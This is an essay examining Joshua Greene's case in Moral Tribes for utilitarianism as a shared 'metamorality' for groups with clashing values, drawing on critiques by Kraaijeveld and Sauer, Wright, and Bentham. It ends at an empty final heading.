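# Utilitarianism as a Practical Tool for Settling Moral Disagreement: Joshua Greene's Deep Pragmatism and the Case Without Objective Value

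## What it means to defend utilitarianism without objective value

Utilitarianism is the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally. Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers usually use "well-being" and "utility" to mean the same thing. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed the view in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It has since significantly influenced economics and public policy, according to *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, the first chapter of an online textbook.

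Philosophical debate about utilitarianism is mostly about whether it is true. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the Harvard psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene instead recommends it as a standard that groups with different moralities could use to settle their disputes. He does not claim that it is the true morality. Following his argument requires some understanding of what utilitarianism is and what it would mean for any moral view to be true.

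### The parts of utilitarianism

A critic can accept some parts of utilitarianism and reject others, so it helps to consider them separately. *Types of Utilitarianism*, the next chapter of the same textbook, divides the theory into four components.

Consequentialism is the claim that only outcomes matter. Consequentialists oppose breaking promises only because it usually does harm, so they think one should break a promise if doing so would save a life. Deontologists think morality consists in rules or duties, such as the duty not to lie, which can bind people even when breaking them would do more good.

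Welfarism is the further claim that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, even when it benefits some people and harms nobody, rejects welfarism. So does someone who thinks a landscape's beauty has value apart from what it does for anyone, or that a wicked man's suffering is good precisely because it is bad for him.

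Impartiality means giving the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. Utilitarians apply this to strangers, foreigners, their own children and animals. Many people think morality permits or even requires them to favour their family and friends.

The remaining component is aggregation, which means combining many people's welfare into one ranking of options. Utilitarians do this by adding. Suppose someone can either save one life or spare each person in a large crowd a mild headache. An opponent of adding may hold that the life comes first however large the crowd. Utilitarians think that some number of headaches, perhaps an enormous one, would outweigh the life. Governments make similar trade-offs when they set speed limits. Very low limits would save lives, but most people judge that this would not justify the inconvenience to so many drivers.

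Caring about everyone's welfare is not enough to make someone a utilitarian. Prioritarians can consider only outcomes and welfare, and favour no particular people, but they are not utilitarians because they give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, whoever they are. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Classical utilitarians hold that it consists only in the balance of good experiences over bad ones, and that the world improves whenever the total goes up, whether because existing people become happier or because new happy people come into being.

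### Realism and anti-realism

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*, Greene (2002) borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone turns a corner, finds a group of youngsters setting fire to a cat for fun, and thinks that this is wrong. Most people in this position do not believe that their own dislike or their community's rules make the act wrong. If the whole community decided that burning cats was fine, most people would think it had made a mistake.

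Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Objective value is value that things have regardless of anyone's attitudes toward them. Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), a realist need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them do so correctly. Only some accounts add that these facts must be independent of human thought.

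The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond. It is made of carbon, and would be even if everybody thought otherwise. It may also be worth $1,000, but it would be worth less if everyone came to think so. Realists think the wrongness of burning the cat is like the diamond's being made of carbon. Anti-realists deny this in three ways. Noncognitivists think that people who say "stealing is wrong" are not trying to state a fact; A. J. Ayer compared it to saying "stealing" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that people who say it are trying to state a fact but always fail, much as an atheist thinks about sentences describing God. Non-objectivists think the sentence can be true, but only in a way that depends on what people think, as the diamond's price does.

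People often wrongly assume that anti-realism implies relativism or indifference. Relativism is the view that a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group. A realist can hold it too, for instance by believing that different castes have different duties as a matter of objective fact. And someone can think that no objective fact makes burning cats wrong and still care enough to try to stop it.

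Moral disagreement is weaker evidence against realism than it is often taken to be, because people also disagree in plenty of fields where nobody doubts that there are facts. Realists can reply that many moral disputes come down to disputes about ordinary facts, that self-interest and emotion distort judgement, or that the parties are talking past each other. Even if the realists are right, the practical problem remains, because two communities that each feel sure they know the moral truth don't get closer to agreement by learning that there is one.

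### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A person who defends utilitarianism might mean that it is true, that it expresses what she cares about, or that it is a good shared standard for people who disagree. These claims need different support, and any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought utilitarianism was true and that a careful thinker could know its basic principles by a kind of intellectual intuition. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the defence of utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), kept most of Sidgwick's system but dropped the claim that its principles can be known. For Smart, they express ultimate attitudes. He appeals to generalised benevolence, a disposition to seek happiness for all mankind or perhaps for all sentient beings, which he thinks can be found in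 any group with whom it is worth discussing ethics. He does not try to prove the system, but hopes to persuade people by showing that some of their other principles rest on confusion, and he accepts that he will not persuade everybody.

This is candid, but it does little to settle a disagreement between two people whose ultimate attitudes differ. Smart concedes that he finds it harder to argue against an opponent who accepts benevolence and adds a principle of justice or fair distribution. If that opponent has thought clearly and still cares about fairness for its own sake, Smart has no error to point to, and the dispute remains after each has stated what he cares about.

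In his dissertation, Greene denies that utilitarianism is true or correct but recommends it as a "public standard" for evaluating actions and policies. He has in mind a version that counts happiness, though he sees no need to settle on one version. He does not recommend it for every part of moral life or think it captures anyone's values completely. But he says that "everyone is a utilitarian in part", meaning that nearly everybody agrees that, other things being equal, it is good to raise someone's happiness and bad to lower it. So a woman who believes that promises bind absolutely could use the standard in a dispute with her neighbours over water rights and still keep her promises at home.

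Defending utilitarianism as a practical standard rather than as the truth about morality changes which objections count against it. Greene considers the theory that an act is wrong if great harm would result from everyone doing it. If everyone flushed the toilet at exactly midnight, the sewers would flood and cause great harm, yet flushing a toilet at midnight is not wrong. This counterexample, however silly, refutes the theory as a claim about moral truth. It hardly matters to someone who wants a workable guideline, since nobody expects everyone to flush at once. A shared standard can still fail if people cannot or will not apply it, or if another standard serves them better.

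Greene presents utilitarianism as a standard for people who still disagree, but he also predicts that people who understand where their moral intuitions come from will end up with utilitarian values. He does not always keep these claims apart, and the second is closer to Smart's position. He offers the prediction as speculation because there are too few such people to study. If it fails, the case for a shared standard could survive, since people can share a measure without sharing their deepest values. If it succeeds, Greene insists, that would not make utilitarianism true, because agreement under favourable conditions is not the same as truth.

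Greene had softened his view of moral truth by the time of *Moral Tribes*. Kraaijeveld and Sauer (2018), in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, report that the book is agnostic about whether moral truth exists and denies only that anyone has direct and reliable access to it without begging the question. They think Greene needs at least this much. If people could find out the moral truth, hardly anyone would settle for a standard just because others could share it. Greene can therefore leave anti-realism unproven, but he has to show that no party to a dispute can demonstrate to the others that it has the truth.

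One objection is that if there is no moral truth, conflict between groups is not truly bad, so nobody needs a standard to end it. Kraaijeveld and Sauer reply that people can want to avoid conflict, and the pain it brings, without holding any view about whether it is morally bad. This seems right, but it doesn't give people who would rather win the conflict a reason to adopt such a standard.

### The best outcome and the way to decide

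A criterion of the best outcome is an account of what makes one option better than another, while a decision procedure is a method people use to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who dismissed utilitarianism because nobody could apply it in practice had confused the two. A theory might be correct about what makes acts right and still be a poor method for making decisions.

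Nobody can foresee every consequence, so many utilitarians apply their criterion to expected welfare, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is then better than a 50 per cent chance of saving 150, because it saves 100 lives on average rather than 75. But most utilitarians do not advise people to calculate this way in everyday life. Working out which breakfast cereal best promotes the general welfare would be absurd, and constant calculation can lead to error and paralysis. They recommend familiar rules, such as not lying and not stealing, because they think people who follow them usually do more good. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares this with golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but players do not calculate forces before swinging. According to the textbook,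 nobody, including the classical utilitarians, is known to have defended utilitarianism as both the criterion and the everyday procedure.

Bales's reply helps those who claim that utilitarianism is true much more than those who recommend it as a tool. If people cannot use the tool, or if using it makes their quarrels worse, a correct criterion does not justify recommending it. Greene makes a related point about the principle that one should do whatever one would approve of if fully informed and fully rational. The principle avoids awkward counterexamples because it gives no practical guidance, so it is useless as a guideline.

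That still leaves open at what point in a dispute to use the tool. Two communities might compare welfare once, to choose between two sets of grazing rules, and the herders could then follow the chosen rules without calculating welfare themselves.

### Two rules for one pasture

Suppose two communities share a pasture. The first is used to grazing one common herd (rule A) and the second to fenced family plots (rule B). This is a simplified variation on a parable in *Deep Pragmatism* (Greene, 2013) about two tribes with different ways of life who move onto the same land. The numbers below are the welfare each community gets.

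| What they do | First community | Second community | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow rule A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Both follow rule B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Each keeps its own rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each community does better under either shared rule than when both go their own way, so each has a reason to want some method of choosing, and neither needs a theory of moral truth to see this. They disagree about which rule to choose, because the first community does better under A and the second under B. They get A if they agree to take the shared rule with the larger total, and B if they agree to take the one with the smaller gap between the communities. Either agreement would settle the dispute, as would a coin toss, which would give them 3 and 2.5 on average.

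(The gap method needs a condition attached. The smallest gap in the table belongs to the standoff, in which everybody has nothing, and a method that looked at the gap alone would select it. The communities have to rule out the standoff first and compare gaps afterwards.)

Needing some shared standard, then, does not show that the standard must be utilitarian. The need to stop fighting and pick something supports adding, equalising and the coin alike. The first community will also notice that adding delivers the rule it already wanted, and the second will notice the same about equalising, so they can continue their dispute over grazing by arguing about which method to use. Utilitarians need a reason for adding that the second community could accept even when it loses as a result.

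Comparing the payoffs in the table also requires a 3 to represent the same amount of welfare for both communities. If each of the second community's units were worth three of the first's, its payoffs would become 6 under A and 9 under B. It would still prefer B, but each method would now favour the other option. The totals would be 10 under A and 11 under B, which favours B, and the gaps would be 2 and 7, which favours A.

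Defending utilitarianism as a good shared standard therefore means answering several questions. Why would people adopt a standard that nobody knows to be true, particularly when it goes against them? What do the 4 and the 2 measure, and would both communities recognise it as worth having? How could anyone tell that a unit on one side equals a unit on the other? Why add the units, when other methods would also end the conflict? And would the standard work in practice, given that communities that agree to count welfare may still disagree about the count?

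## Greene's argument in Moral Tribes

The quarrel over two grazing rules is a simplified version of the story that opens Greene's *Moral Tribes* (2013), in which four tribes fight because each believes the others live wrongly. Greene then works towards utilitarianism in stages. He explains what causes the fighting, argues that nobody can end it by establishing the moral truth, looks for something all the tribes care about anyway, and turns that into a rule for deciding between them.

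### Four tribes and two tragedies

Greene's four tribes live around a forest (pp. 1-5 of the 2013 edition). In the east, every family may keep the same number of sheep on a common pasture. In the west, larger families may keep more. The northerners have no common land. Each family owns a fenced plot, and the elders do little besides enforce promises and property rights. The southerners share their animals as well as their pasture and divide the proceeds equally. All four tribes survive, but each system has drawbacks. Some northerners die every winter from lack of food and warmth, and the southern elders spend their time hearing complaints about lazy workers.

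Then a fire destroys the forest, rain turns the land into fresh pasture, and everyone moves in. A southern sheep wanders into a northerner's field and he returns it. When another wanders in, he demands a fee. The southerners refuse to pay, so he slaughters the sheep. After a few rounds of revenge, people are setting fire to buildings with children inside. More tribes arrive with their own rules, including one that women must cover their earlobes in public.

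Greene's story continues one that the ecologist Garrett Hardin told in 1968, about herders who share a pasture where each can add animals freely (p. 19). Suppose there are ten herders, and one more animal sells for 10 but costs the group 20 in lost grazing. Its owner collects the 10 and bears only a tenth of the loss, or 2, so adding it is profitable. But if all ten add an animal, each collects 10 and loses 20, and if they keep adding animals they destroy the pasture. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons.

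Greene thinks morality evolved to solve Hardin's tragedy of the commons. He defines morality as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperation (p. 23). Guilt, empathy and anger at cheats make people put "Us" ahead of "Me". He compares these quick emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, and slow, deliberate reasoning to its manual mode (p. 15).

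The automatic settings work much less well between groups. Natural selection favoured cooperation because cooperators outcompeted their rivals, so people's generosity tends not to extend beyond their own group. Each tribe also trains its members' feelings to fit its own rules. When a southerner demands a share of a northerner's harvest and the northerner refuses, both are sincerely indignant, one at the demand and the other at the refusal. Greene calls this the tragedy of commonsense morality, in which groups that are all moral by their own standards fight partly because of their morality (pp. 4-5). He concludes that they need a metamorality to settle disputes between groups, as ordinary morality does within a group (p. 147).

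### Do groups fight over values?

The two communities with rules A and B had a conflict of interest, since each preferred the rule that gave it more welfare. The northerners in Greene's story are different, because they would go on defending private plots even if common herds would make them better off.

Few real conflicts are this clear, as Greene acknowledges. He lists five obstacles to cooperation between groups (p. 148): favouritism towards one's own side, disagreement about the proper terms of cooperation, loyalty to particular gods, leaders and books, a sense of fairness skewed by self-interest, and a biased view of the facts. In a talk that autumn, the Carnegie Council's *Moral Tribes* (2013), he spoke of groups with different values and different interests, and he used nearly the same words in a later podcast interview, Giving What We Can's *Joshua Greene* (2021). Still, the book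 emphasises values, and a metamorality is a remedy for clashing values.

Some of his evidence supports this emphasis. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had members of small societies around the world play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing (pp. 70-73). Among the Machiguenga of Peru, proposers offered 25 per cent on average, and only one responder in 25 refused. In Western countries the average offer is about 44 per cent, and responders turn down about half of the offers below 20 per cent. The Au of Papua New Guinea often offered more than half, and their responders rejected generous offers as often as stingy ones, because in their society accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt. So people who face the same choice for the same stakes can have different ideas of what they owe each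 other. But because the players dealt with members of their own society, the results don't show how often these differences make groups fight.

The journalist Robert Wright disputed Greene's diagnosis in *Why Can't We All Just Get Along?*, his 2013 review of the book for *The Atlantic*. He claimed that the world's gravest conflicts are over disputed facts, not disputed values. Two nations can agree that unprovoked attacks are wrong and still go to war because each is sure that the other attacked first. Wright's claim prompted a reply, *What Fuels the Fighting*, on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford.

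Much of the best evidence for Wright's view is in Greene's third chapter. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had (pp. 95-96). In every pair the force climbed, until both were pressing about twenty times as hard as at the start. The brain dampens sensations it expects, so a push feels weaker to the person who delivers it than to the person who receives it. The participants had no disagreement about values and were following the same fair rule, but it made things worse because each of them misjudged the facts.

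Other experiments in the chapter suggest that people's values sometimes follow from the side they are on. Geoffrey Cohen showed American liberals and conservatives two welfare plans, one very generous and one very meagre (p. 89). Without labels, liberals tended to like the generous plan more than conservatives did. Labelling the plans as Democratic or Republican removed the effect of their content, and liberals preferred a meagre Democratic plan to a generous Republican one. Fieke Harinck and colleagues randomly assigned strangers to act as defence lawyer or prosecutor and had them bargain over sentences in four criminal cases (pp. 86-88). Pairs told to think of their own careers found more of the deals that benefited both sides than pairs told to seek justice. The negotiators acquired their rival ideas of justice from their assigned roles, and those ideas made it harder to find such deals.

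All this complicates the diagnosis but does not overturn it. Some disputes would plainly continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. People who agree about every detail of how a fetus develops still disagree about abortion. In other disputes, people disagree about the facts because they disagree about whom to trust. One of Greene's tribes claims the new pastures as its ancestral home, and when outsiders ask for evidence, it points to its holy book (p. 68).

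Wright's objection weakens Greene's solution more than his account of the problem. If two groups already share values but disagree about facts, they don't need a shared standard of value. A utilitarian standard might give them more to fight about, since it makes every dispute depend on predictions about who will be happy. In the talk at the Carnegie Council, Greene agreed that both sides will distort the evidence, but he argued that there are facts about what makes people happy, so they can learn something over time. He sees no such prospect in arguments about rights.

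### Doing whatever works best

One way to test whether a dispute is about values is to assume the facts are settled and see whether people still disagree. Greene does this with his herders (pp. 149-153). He first suggests that they do whatever works best, and both northerners and southerners agree, since each tribe is sure that its own system works best. He then asks the northerners to suppose that collectivism makes life go better overall. After calling the question stupid, some admit that they would then have to favour collectivism. But their Great Elder explains that a society must be judged by its justice and that it is wrong for the lazy to claim what others have earned, whatever the benefits, and the crowd cheers. The southerners react in the same way when asked to suppose that individualism works better.

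Greene acknowledges that he made up these responses (p. 152). He thinks the psychology behind them is sound, and it probably is, but his clearest case of a conflict over values still rests on a thought experiment.

Greene concludes from this that people like the idea of doing whatever works best until they realise that it might go against them. Utilitarians accept it anyway, which is why Greene calls their view deep pragmatism (p. 153). In ordinary speech, being pragmatic can mean taking the quickest way out of trouble, as when a council pays off its angriest herder to get through the week. A deep pragmatist cares about long-run results. Being pragmatic can also mean pursuing any goal flexibly, so a convinced collectivist might run a commune pragmatically without ever asking whether it should be a commune. A deep pragmatist does ask, and will change the system if another one works better.

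In philosophy, "pragmatism" usually refers to the American school of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who explained the meaning or truth of ideas through their practical consequences. Greene notes only that the word often has a different meaning in philosophy (p. 153). Someone could accept everything James said about truth and still deny that the best society is the happiest one. Greene calls his view "deep pragmatism" partly because he dislikes the name "utilitarianism". In the Prindle Institute interview *Morality Scaled Up with Joshua Greene*, he complained that "utilitarian" makes people think of laundry rooms and parking garages, or of someone going through life with a spreadsheet.

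"Whatever works best" gives no guidance until someone says what counts as working. Greene chooses happiness rather than wealth, because a society could be rich and miserable (pp. 154-155). By happiness he means the overall quality of a person's experience, including freedom from misery. This is much wider than the usual sense, which brings to mind things like ice cream and summer evenings (pp. 156-161). When he had to rank his ten most important values at school, he put happiness about fourth, after family and friends, but it bothered him that happiness seemed to be part of the other values on the list. Replacing worn brake pads protects the happiness of the driver and of everyone she might otherwise hit. Volunteering at a homeless shelter also protects happiness, even if the volunteer doesn't enjoy it. Valuing happiness in this sense means valuing everything whose absence would make someone's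 experience worse.

He supports this with a chain of questions (p. 160). A person goes to work partly for money, wants money to buy food, and wants food because eating is pleasant, hunger is not, and food keeps the family alive to enjoy life together. After that the answers run out. But such a chain need not end in happiness for everyone. A southern elder who is asked why shares should be equal may say that the herders are equals, and stop there. Greene grants something like this. He calls it an overstatement that happiness is the one ultimate value (p. 161), and later claims only that a great many such chains end in happiness, whether or not all of them do (p. 203).

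### Three routes to moral truth

Before he settles for happiness as a compromise, Greene considers whether the tribes could find the moral truth in religion, reason or science (pp. 178-188).

Greene first challenges religion with a dilemma from Plato. Either God forbids rape because it is wrong, in which case its wrongness doesn't depend on God, or it is wrong only because God forbids it, in which case God's commands look arbitrary. Greene admits that theologians have replies and doesn't rely on the argument. His main objection is that people cannot establish what God wants without assuming what is in dispute (pp. 179-182). He reprints an open letter to a radio host who had cited Leviticus against homosexuality. The writer satirically asks her what price he should expect for selling his daughter into slavery, as Exodus allows. A believer has to decide which passages still bind, and believers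 of different faiths have to decide whose book counts. Greene leaves open the possibility that one tribe is right about God's will (p. 182), but that tribe cannot show this to the others.

He then turns to the hope that people could use reason to prove moral truths as mathematicians prove theorems (pp. 183-185). Proofs start from axioms, such as Euclid's assumption that a straight line can join any two points. A moral system would need axioms that are self-evident and strong enough to settle real disputes, and Greene says centuries of effort have not produced any. If Joe argues from his premises to the conclusion that abortion is wrong, and Jane dislikes the conclusion, she can reject one of the premises without making a logical mistake. Reasoning can make each person's views more consistent, which Greene thinks valuable, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a right to life against a right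 to choose.

The scientific route starts from the finding that morality evolved to make cooperation possible, and infers that the right morality is the one that best promotes cooperation (pp. 185-188). Greene objects that evolution promotes cooperation only so far as it spreads genes, and may promote genocide for the same reason. He adds that a purpose isn't good just because something evolved to serve it, and that cooperation isn't the highest good in any case. The Borg in *Star Trek*, a collective of part-machine drones who absorb every species they meet, cooperate perfectly, but nobody would want to join them. The natural reply is that cooperation is valuable because of the happiness it brings, but that reply appeals to happiness instead of evolution.

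Greene tests the evolutionary standard by trying to settle an argument with it (p. 187). If banning abortion turned out to spread human genes more effectively, supporters of abortion rights would not change their minds, and he thinks they would be right not to. But "do whatever produces the most happiness" also does badly in this test. An opponent of abortion who learned that legal abortion makes people happier would probably not change her mind either, any more than the Great Elders did. If Greene's standard has an advantage, it is that both sides already care about happiness, while neither cares about spreading genes.

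Greene then gives up looking for moral truth and looks for values that the tribes share (pp. 188-189). He warns that shared words can hide a lack of shared values. Two families who both value "family" may agree about parental leave but fight bitterly over what one family's child did to the other's. He says the same of "freedom", "fairness" and "human rights".

### Five buttons

To find values that people really share, Greene asks which buttons they would press (pp. 190-193). He takes the idea from an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a couple can press a button to receive $200,000, but a stranger will die if they do. For his own buttons, Greene deliberately uses more mundane choices.

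| Choice | Expected answer | What Greene infers, if all else is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Press to avoid breaking your own kneecap | Press | People prefer more happiness for themselves |
| Press to avoid breaking your kneecap, at the cost of a mosquito bite | Press | They accept a small loss for a larger gain |
| Press to save a stranger's kneecap | Press | They prefer more happiness for others too |
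| Save one person's kneecap, or ten people's | Ten | They prefer to help more people |
| Save two people from mosquito bites, or one from a broken kneecap | The kneecap | They prefer a larger total across people |

Greene thinks it is a strength that the answers are obvious, because he wants a foundation that nobody will dispute. He claims that members of every tribe can feel the pull of these answers, but he labels this a conjecture and invites anthropologists to check it (p. 193). He doesn't say that every human being would press. Psychopaths might not, and he says that anyone unwilling to lift a finger to spare a stranger serious suffering is not part of the conversation (pp. 191-192).

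Even if the conjecture is right, the answers to these questions show less than they seem to. In the three questions that involve strangers, the person pressing the button gives up nothing, whereas any rule that herders choose for a shared pasture will require some of them to give up something for people they may dislike. A preference is also weaker than a duty, since someone can gladly press the button to save ten kneecaps without thinking that morality requires everyone always to bring about the larger total.

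The answers also do not show that people add up harms across individuals. Someone who rejects such adding, and would save one life rather than prevent any number of headaches, would also give all five expected answers. To distinguish her from a utilitarian, Greene would need a sixth question, such as whether to save one person from a broken kneecap or a million people from mosquito bites. The answer would be much less obvious, so it could not serve as a foundation in the same way.

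### Why manual mode leans towards utilitarianism

Greene also draws on psychology to argue that utilitarianism can be common ground (pp. 194-204). The same emotions respond to different things in different tribes, so their automatic settings differ, and no tribe's gut reactions are consistently utilitarian. But manual mode, he says, is much the same in every healthy person. This would explain why everyone can see the sense in utilitarianism but also finds it repellent at some point.

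Manual mode depends mainly on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, and Greene describes it as a general-purpose problem solver. A thermostat is a very simple problem solver with one goal, a certain temperature, and it acts until the room reaches it. Human planning has the same basic form, with far more goals and possible actions. If someone offered you $10,000 to be at the post office in Oxford, Maine, at noon next Friday, no instinct would get you there. You would have to work backwards from the goal to flights, a car and perhaps a favour from your sister.

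Unlike a thermostat, a person also has to make trade-offs. Iced tea at $8 is a bad buy if the shop next door sells it for $2, unless the $8 tea comes with a free sandwich or the local crime boss wants you to buy from his cousin. A good planner compares all the expected results of each option, including side effects, and picks the best option. Greene thinks this is where the "maximise" in "maximise happiness impartially" comes from (p. 203).

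"Impartially" needs a separate explanation, because a planner can be perfectly selfish. Greene suggests that rivals of equal strength will tend to settle on equal shares. He also borrows from the philosopher Peter Singer the idea that other people seem as special to themselves as I do to myself, so I am no more special than they are (p. 200). He admits that a person can recognise this and remain selfish. He suspects that empathy leads people from this recognition to the ideal of impartiality, but says he doesn't know how the ideal took hold (p. 201). He is confident only that people grasp it by reasoning. Adam Smith observed that the prospect of losing a little finger tomorrow would keep a man awake, while news that thousands will die in a distant earthquake might not. Yet the same man can see that it would be monstrous to save his finger at the cost of their lives.

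The word "happiness" in Greene's summary comes from the chains of "why?" described earlier, so manual mode supplies one of the summary's three words. Greene writes that manual mode is not inherently utilitarian but is inclined to adopt utilitarianism when it looks for a moral philosophy (p. 198). He also says that it can apply non-utilitarian principles (p. 173). A northern elder who wants a country in which people keep what they earn can use manual mode to plan for it as efficiently as a utilitarian plans for happiness.

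Kraaijeveld and Sauer also point out that if shared brain machinery counts in favour of manual mode, it should count in favour of the automatic settings too, since everyone has those as well. Greene can reply that tribes share the emotions but not what triggers them, whereas they all do the same arithmetic. This is true, but people who do the same arithmetic may still be counting different things. Reasoning may also fail to bring them closer to agreement. When the interviewer at the Prindle Institute suggested that people use manual mode to rationalise what they already believe, Greene agreed that they often do. He said that manual mode helps only when it produces a case that could convince a comparably reasonable person on the other side.

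### Which premises carry the conclusion

Kraaijeveld and Sauer set the whole argument out as 26 numbered claims, which they sort into separate arguments that feed the conclusion.

| Claims | Conclusion | Premises it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1-5 | Groups need a metamorality | Tribes draw conflicting values from morality (3); no moral truth grounds any one tribe's values (4) |
| 6-9 | It should not rest on anti-utilitarian intuitions | These intuitions react to irrelevant features of a case (6) and miss relevant ones (7) |
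| 10-13 | It should rest on shared values | There is no moral truth, or nobody has access to it (10); a metamorality has to supply common ground (12) |
| 14-18 | Utilitarianism is the most complete metamorality | Everyone prefers more happiness if all else is equal (14-16); without that qualifier, the preference is utilitarianism (17) |
| 19-21 | Manual-mode thinking is a good basis for shared values | Manual mode leans towards utilitarianism (19); everyone has it (20) |
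| 22-26 | The metamorality should be utilitarian | The conclusions above |

Wright objects to claim 3. Claim 4 is an outright denial of moral truth, which Greene does not make in the book (p. 188) and does not need to make.

The problem is in claim 17. It is true almost by definition, since someone who prefers the larger total of happiness, with no exceptions, ranks outcomes as a utilitarian does. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to drop the exceptions. Kraaijeveld and Sauer have Greene conclude that utilitarianism is the best candidate for a shared value (25). The support for "shared" comes from claims 14 to 16, which keep the qualifier, while the support for "best" comes from claim 18, which requires dropping it, so no single version of the principle has both properties.

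Claims 6 to 9 seem the most likely to supply the missing reason. If the feelings that make people hesitate to maximise happiness are unreliable, people may ignore them, and then there is little reason to keep the qualifier. Kraaijeveld and Sauer think Greene isn't entitled to these claims. In their view, intuitions can be unreliable only if there is a moral truth for them to miss, and the rest of his argument depends on no one being able to reach such a truth. They advise him to give up claims 6 to 9 and think his argument would survive the loss. The loss seems more serious than they suggest, because without those claims nothing in their list explains why a herder should let happiness override the other things she cares about.

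### From "all else equal" to "maximise"

Greene sees the gap himself (p. 193). He writes that everyone is willing to maximise happiness so long as it doesn't conflict with something else they value, and he calls this qualified commitment "perfectly agreeable, but also toothless". Without the qualifier, utilitarianism can in principle resolve any moral disagreement, given enough facts, but people no longer all agree with it. His example is pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

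People can share a value without giving it the same priority. Suppose the herders must choose between two plans. The common-herd plan produces 10 units of happiness and shares things equally. The private-plots plan produces 8 and lets people keep what they earn. A northerner and a southerner both care about happiness, but the northerner gives 5 extra points to any plan that lets people keep what they earn, while the southerner gives 5 extra points to any plan that shares things equally.

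| Plan | Happiness | Northerner's score | Southerner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common herd | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Private plots | 8 | 13 | 8 |

Both herders would press all of Greene's buttons. Between two plans that treated earnings and shares alike, both would choose the one that produced more happiness. But they still disagree here, and their common concern for happiness gives the northerner no reason to drop his 5 points.

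Happiness is also not the only thing that passes this test. All else equal, most people in most places would rather that promises were kept, the innocent went unpunished and people could choose their own work. Someone could write button questions like Greene's about promise-keeping, collect the expected answers, drop "all else equal" and conclude that everyone should maximise the number of kept promises. Nobody would accept that conclusion, so Greene needs a reason to treat happiness differently.

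One reason Greene gives for using utilitarianism to settle moral disagreements is that, if unqualified, it always yields an answer. But so does any instruction to maximise a single quantity, such as the number of sheep. A better reason is that happiness lies behind most other values. Counting happiness already gives some weight to promises and freedom, because people suffer without them. This would be decisive if happiness lay behind all other values, but Greene has conceded that it may not, and the values that tribes fight over most bitterly are likely to be among the exceptions. Kraaijeveld and Sauer come close to making this point when they ask why a tribe should trade its own sources of meaning for an abstract ideal of happiness. They think Greene can fairly answer that his proposal is for people who want a way out of the conflict, but they count it as a limitation that the deepest conflicts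 tend to be over the values people are least willing to give up.

*Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an essay on a website devoted to utilitarianism, reviews evidence that people depart from the theory on impartiality, on maximising and on whether only consequences matter. The essay concludes that psychology cannot show the theory to be correct, though it can weaken some of the intuitive arguments against it. Greene likewise denies that science proves utilitarianism (p. 189).

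In Greene's defence, any standard that settles disputes will lose some agreement when it starts to do so, because it must go against somebody's values. That people like utilitarianism less once it can overrule them is therefore a weak objection. The test is whether they would like the alternatives even less. Greene addressed this at the Carnegie Council, where he described his proposal as "everybody's second moral language", which nobody speaks most comfortably but all can agree on.

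This suggests a different argument from the one about buttons. Suppose that each of the four tribes ranks its own rule first, "whatever produces the most happiness" second, and the other tribes' rules after that. In a vote between the happiness standard and any one tribe's rule, the other three tribes will choose the happiness standard, so it wins without anyone having to believe that happiness matters more than everything else.

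The argument works only if the tribes rank happiness second, and the button questions don't test that. The tribes' ranking may also depend on what they expect the happiness standard to recommend. A northerner who suspects that maximizing happiness would favour common herds has good reason to rank it below the western rule, which would at least let him keep his own sheep.

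## What can support a moral standard if none is known to be true

Suppose a northerner loses a dispute under the happiness standard and asks why he should accept the result. Someone who believed utilitarianism was true could tell him he was mistaken about morality. Greene has given up that answer, so he needs another. Earlier philosophers had proposed several.

### A test that other people can check

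Bentham wanted a standard that lay outside the feelings of the person using it. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) contrasts the principle of utility, which approves of an act because it tends to make the people it affects happier, with the principle of sympathy and antipathy. Someone who follows the latter approves or disapproves simply because he feels that way, which Bentham thought arbitrary. He believed that most moralists did this under grander names, such as the moral sense or the law of nature, and presented their own feelings as reasons for everyone else.

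Bentham asks a moralist who relies on his own feelings whether he means to impose them on everyone or to let other people follow theirs. He says that imposing them would be despotic, and that letting everyone follow their own would leave as many standards of right and wrong as there are people. Greene's tribes could ask each other the same question.

Bentham thinks the principle of utility cannot be proved, because people use it to prove everything else and proofs have to start somewhere. He also claims that words such as "ought" and "right" have a meaning only when people interpret them through utility. This is implausible, because the crowd understood the northerners' Great Elder when he said that justice mattered more than benefits.

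Bentham's demand for an outside test is more persuasive. If a southerner predicts that common herds will leave fewer people hungry, a northerner who dislikes him can wait for winter and count. Nobody can check the southerner's sense of injustice that way. But other standards also meet Bentham's demand. The rule "Each herder keeps the lambs his own ewes bear" refers to ewes and lambs, which are easier to count than happiness. The demand gives Bentham a good reason to reject bare feeling as a standard, but not to prefer utilitarianism to a clear rule of property. People still have to choose between those two, and they may rely on the feelings Bentham wanted to avoid.

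### Every demand as a claim

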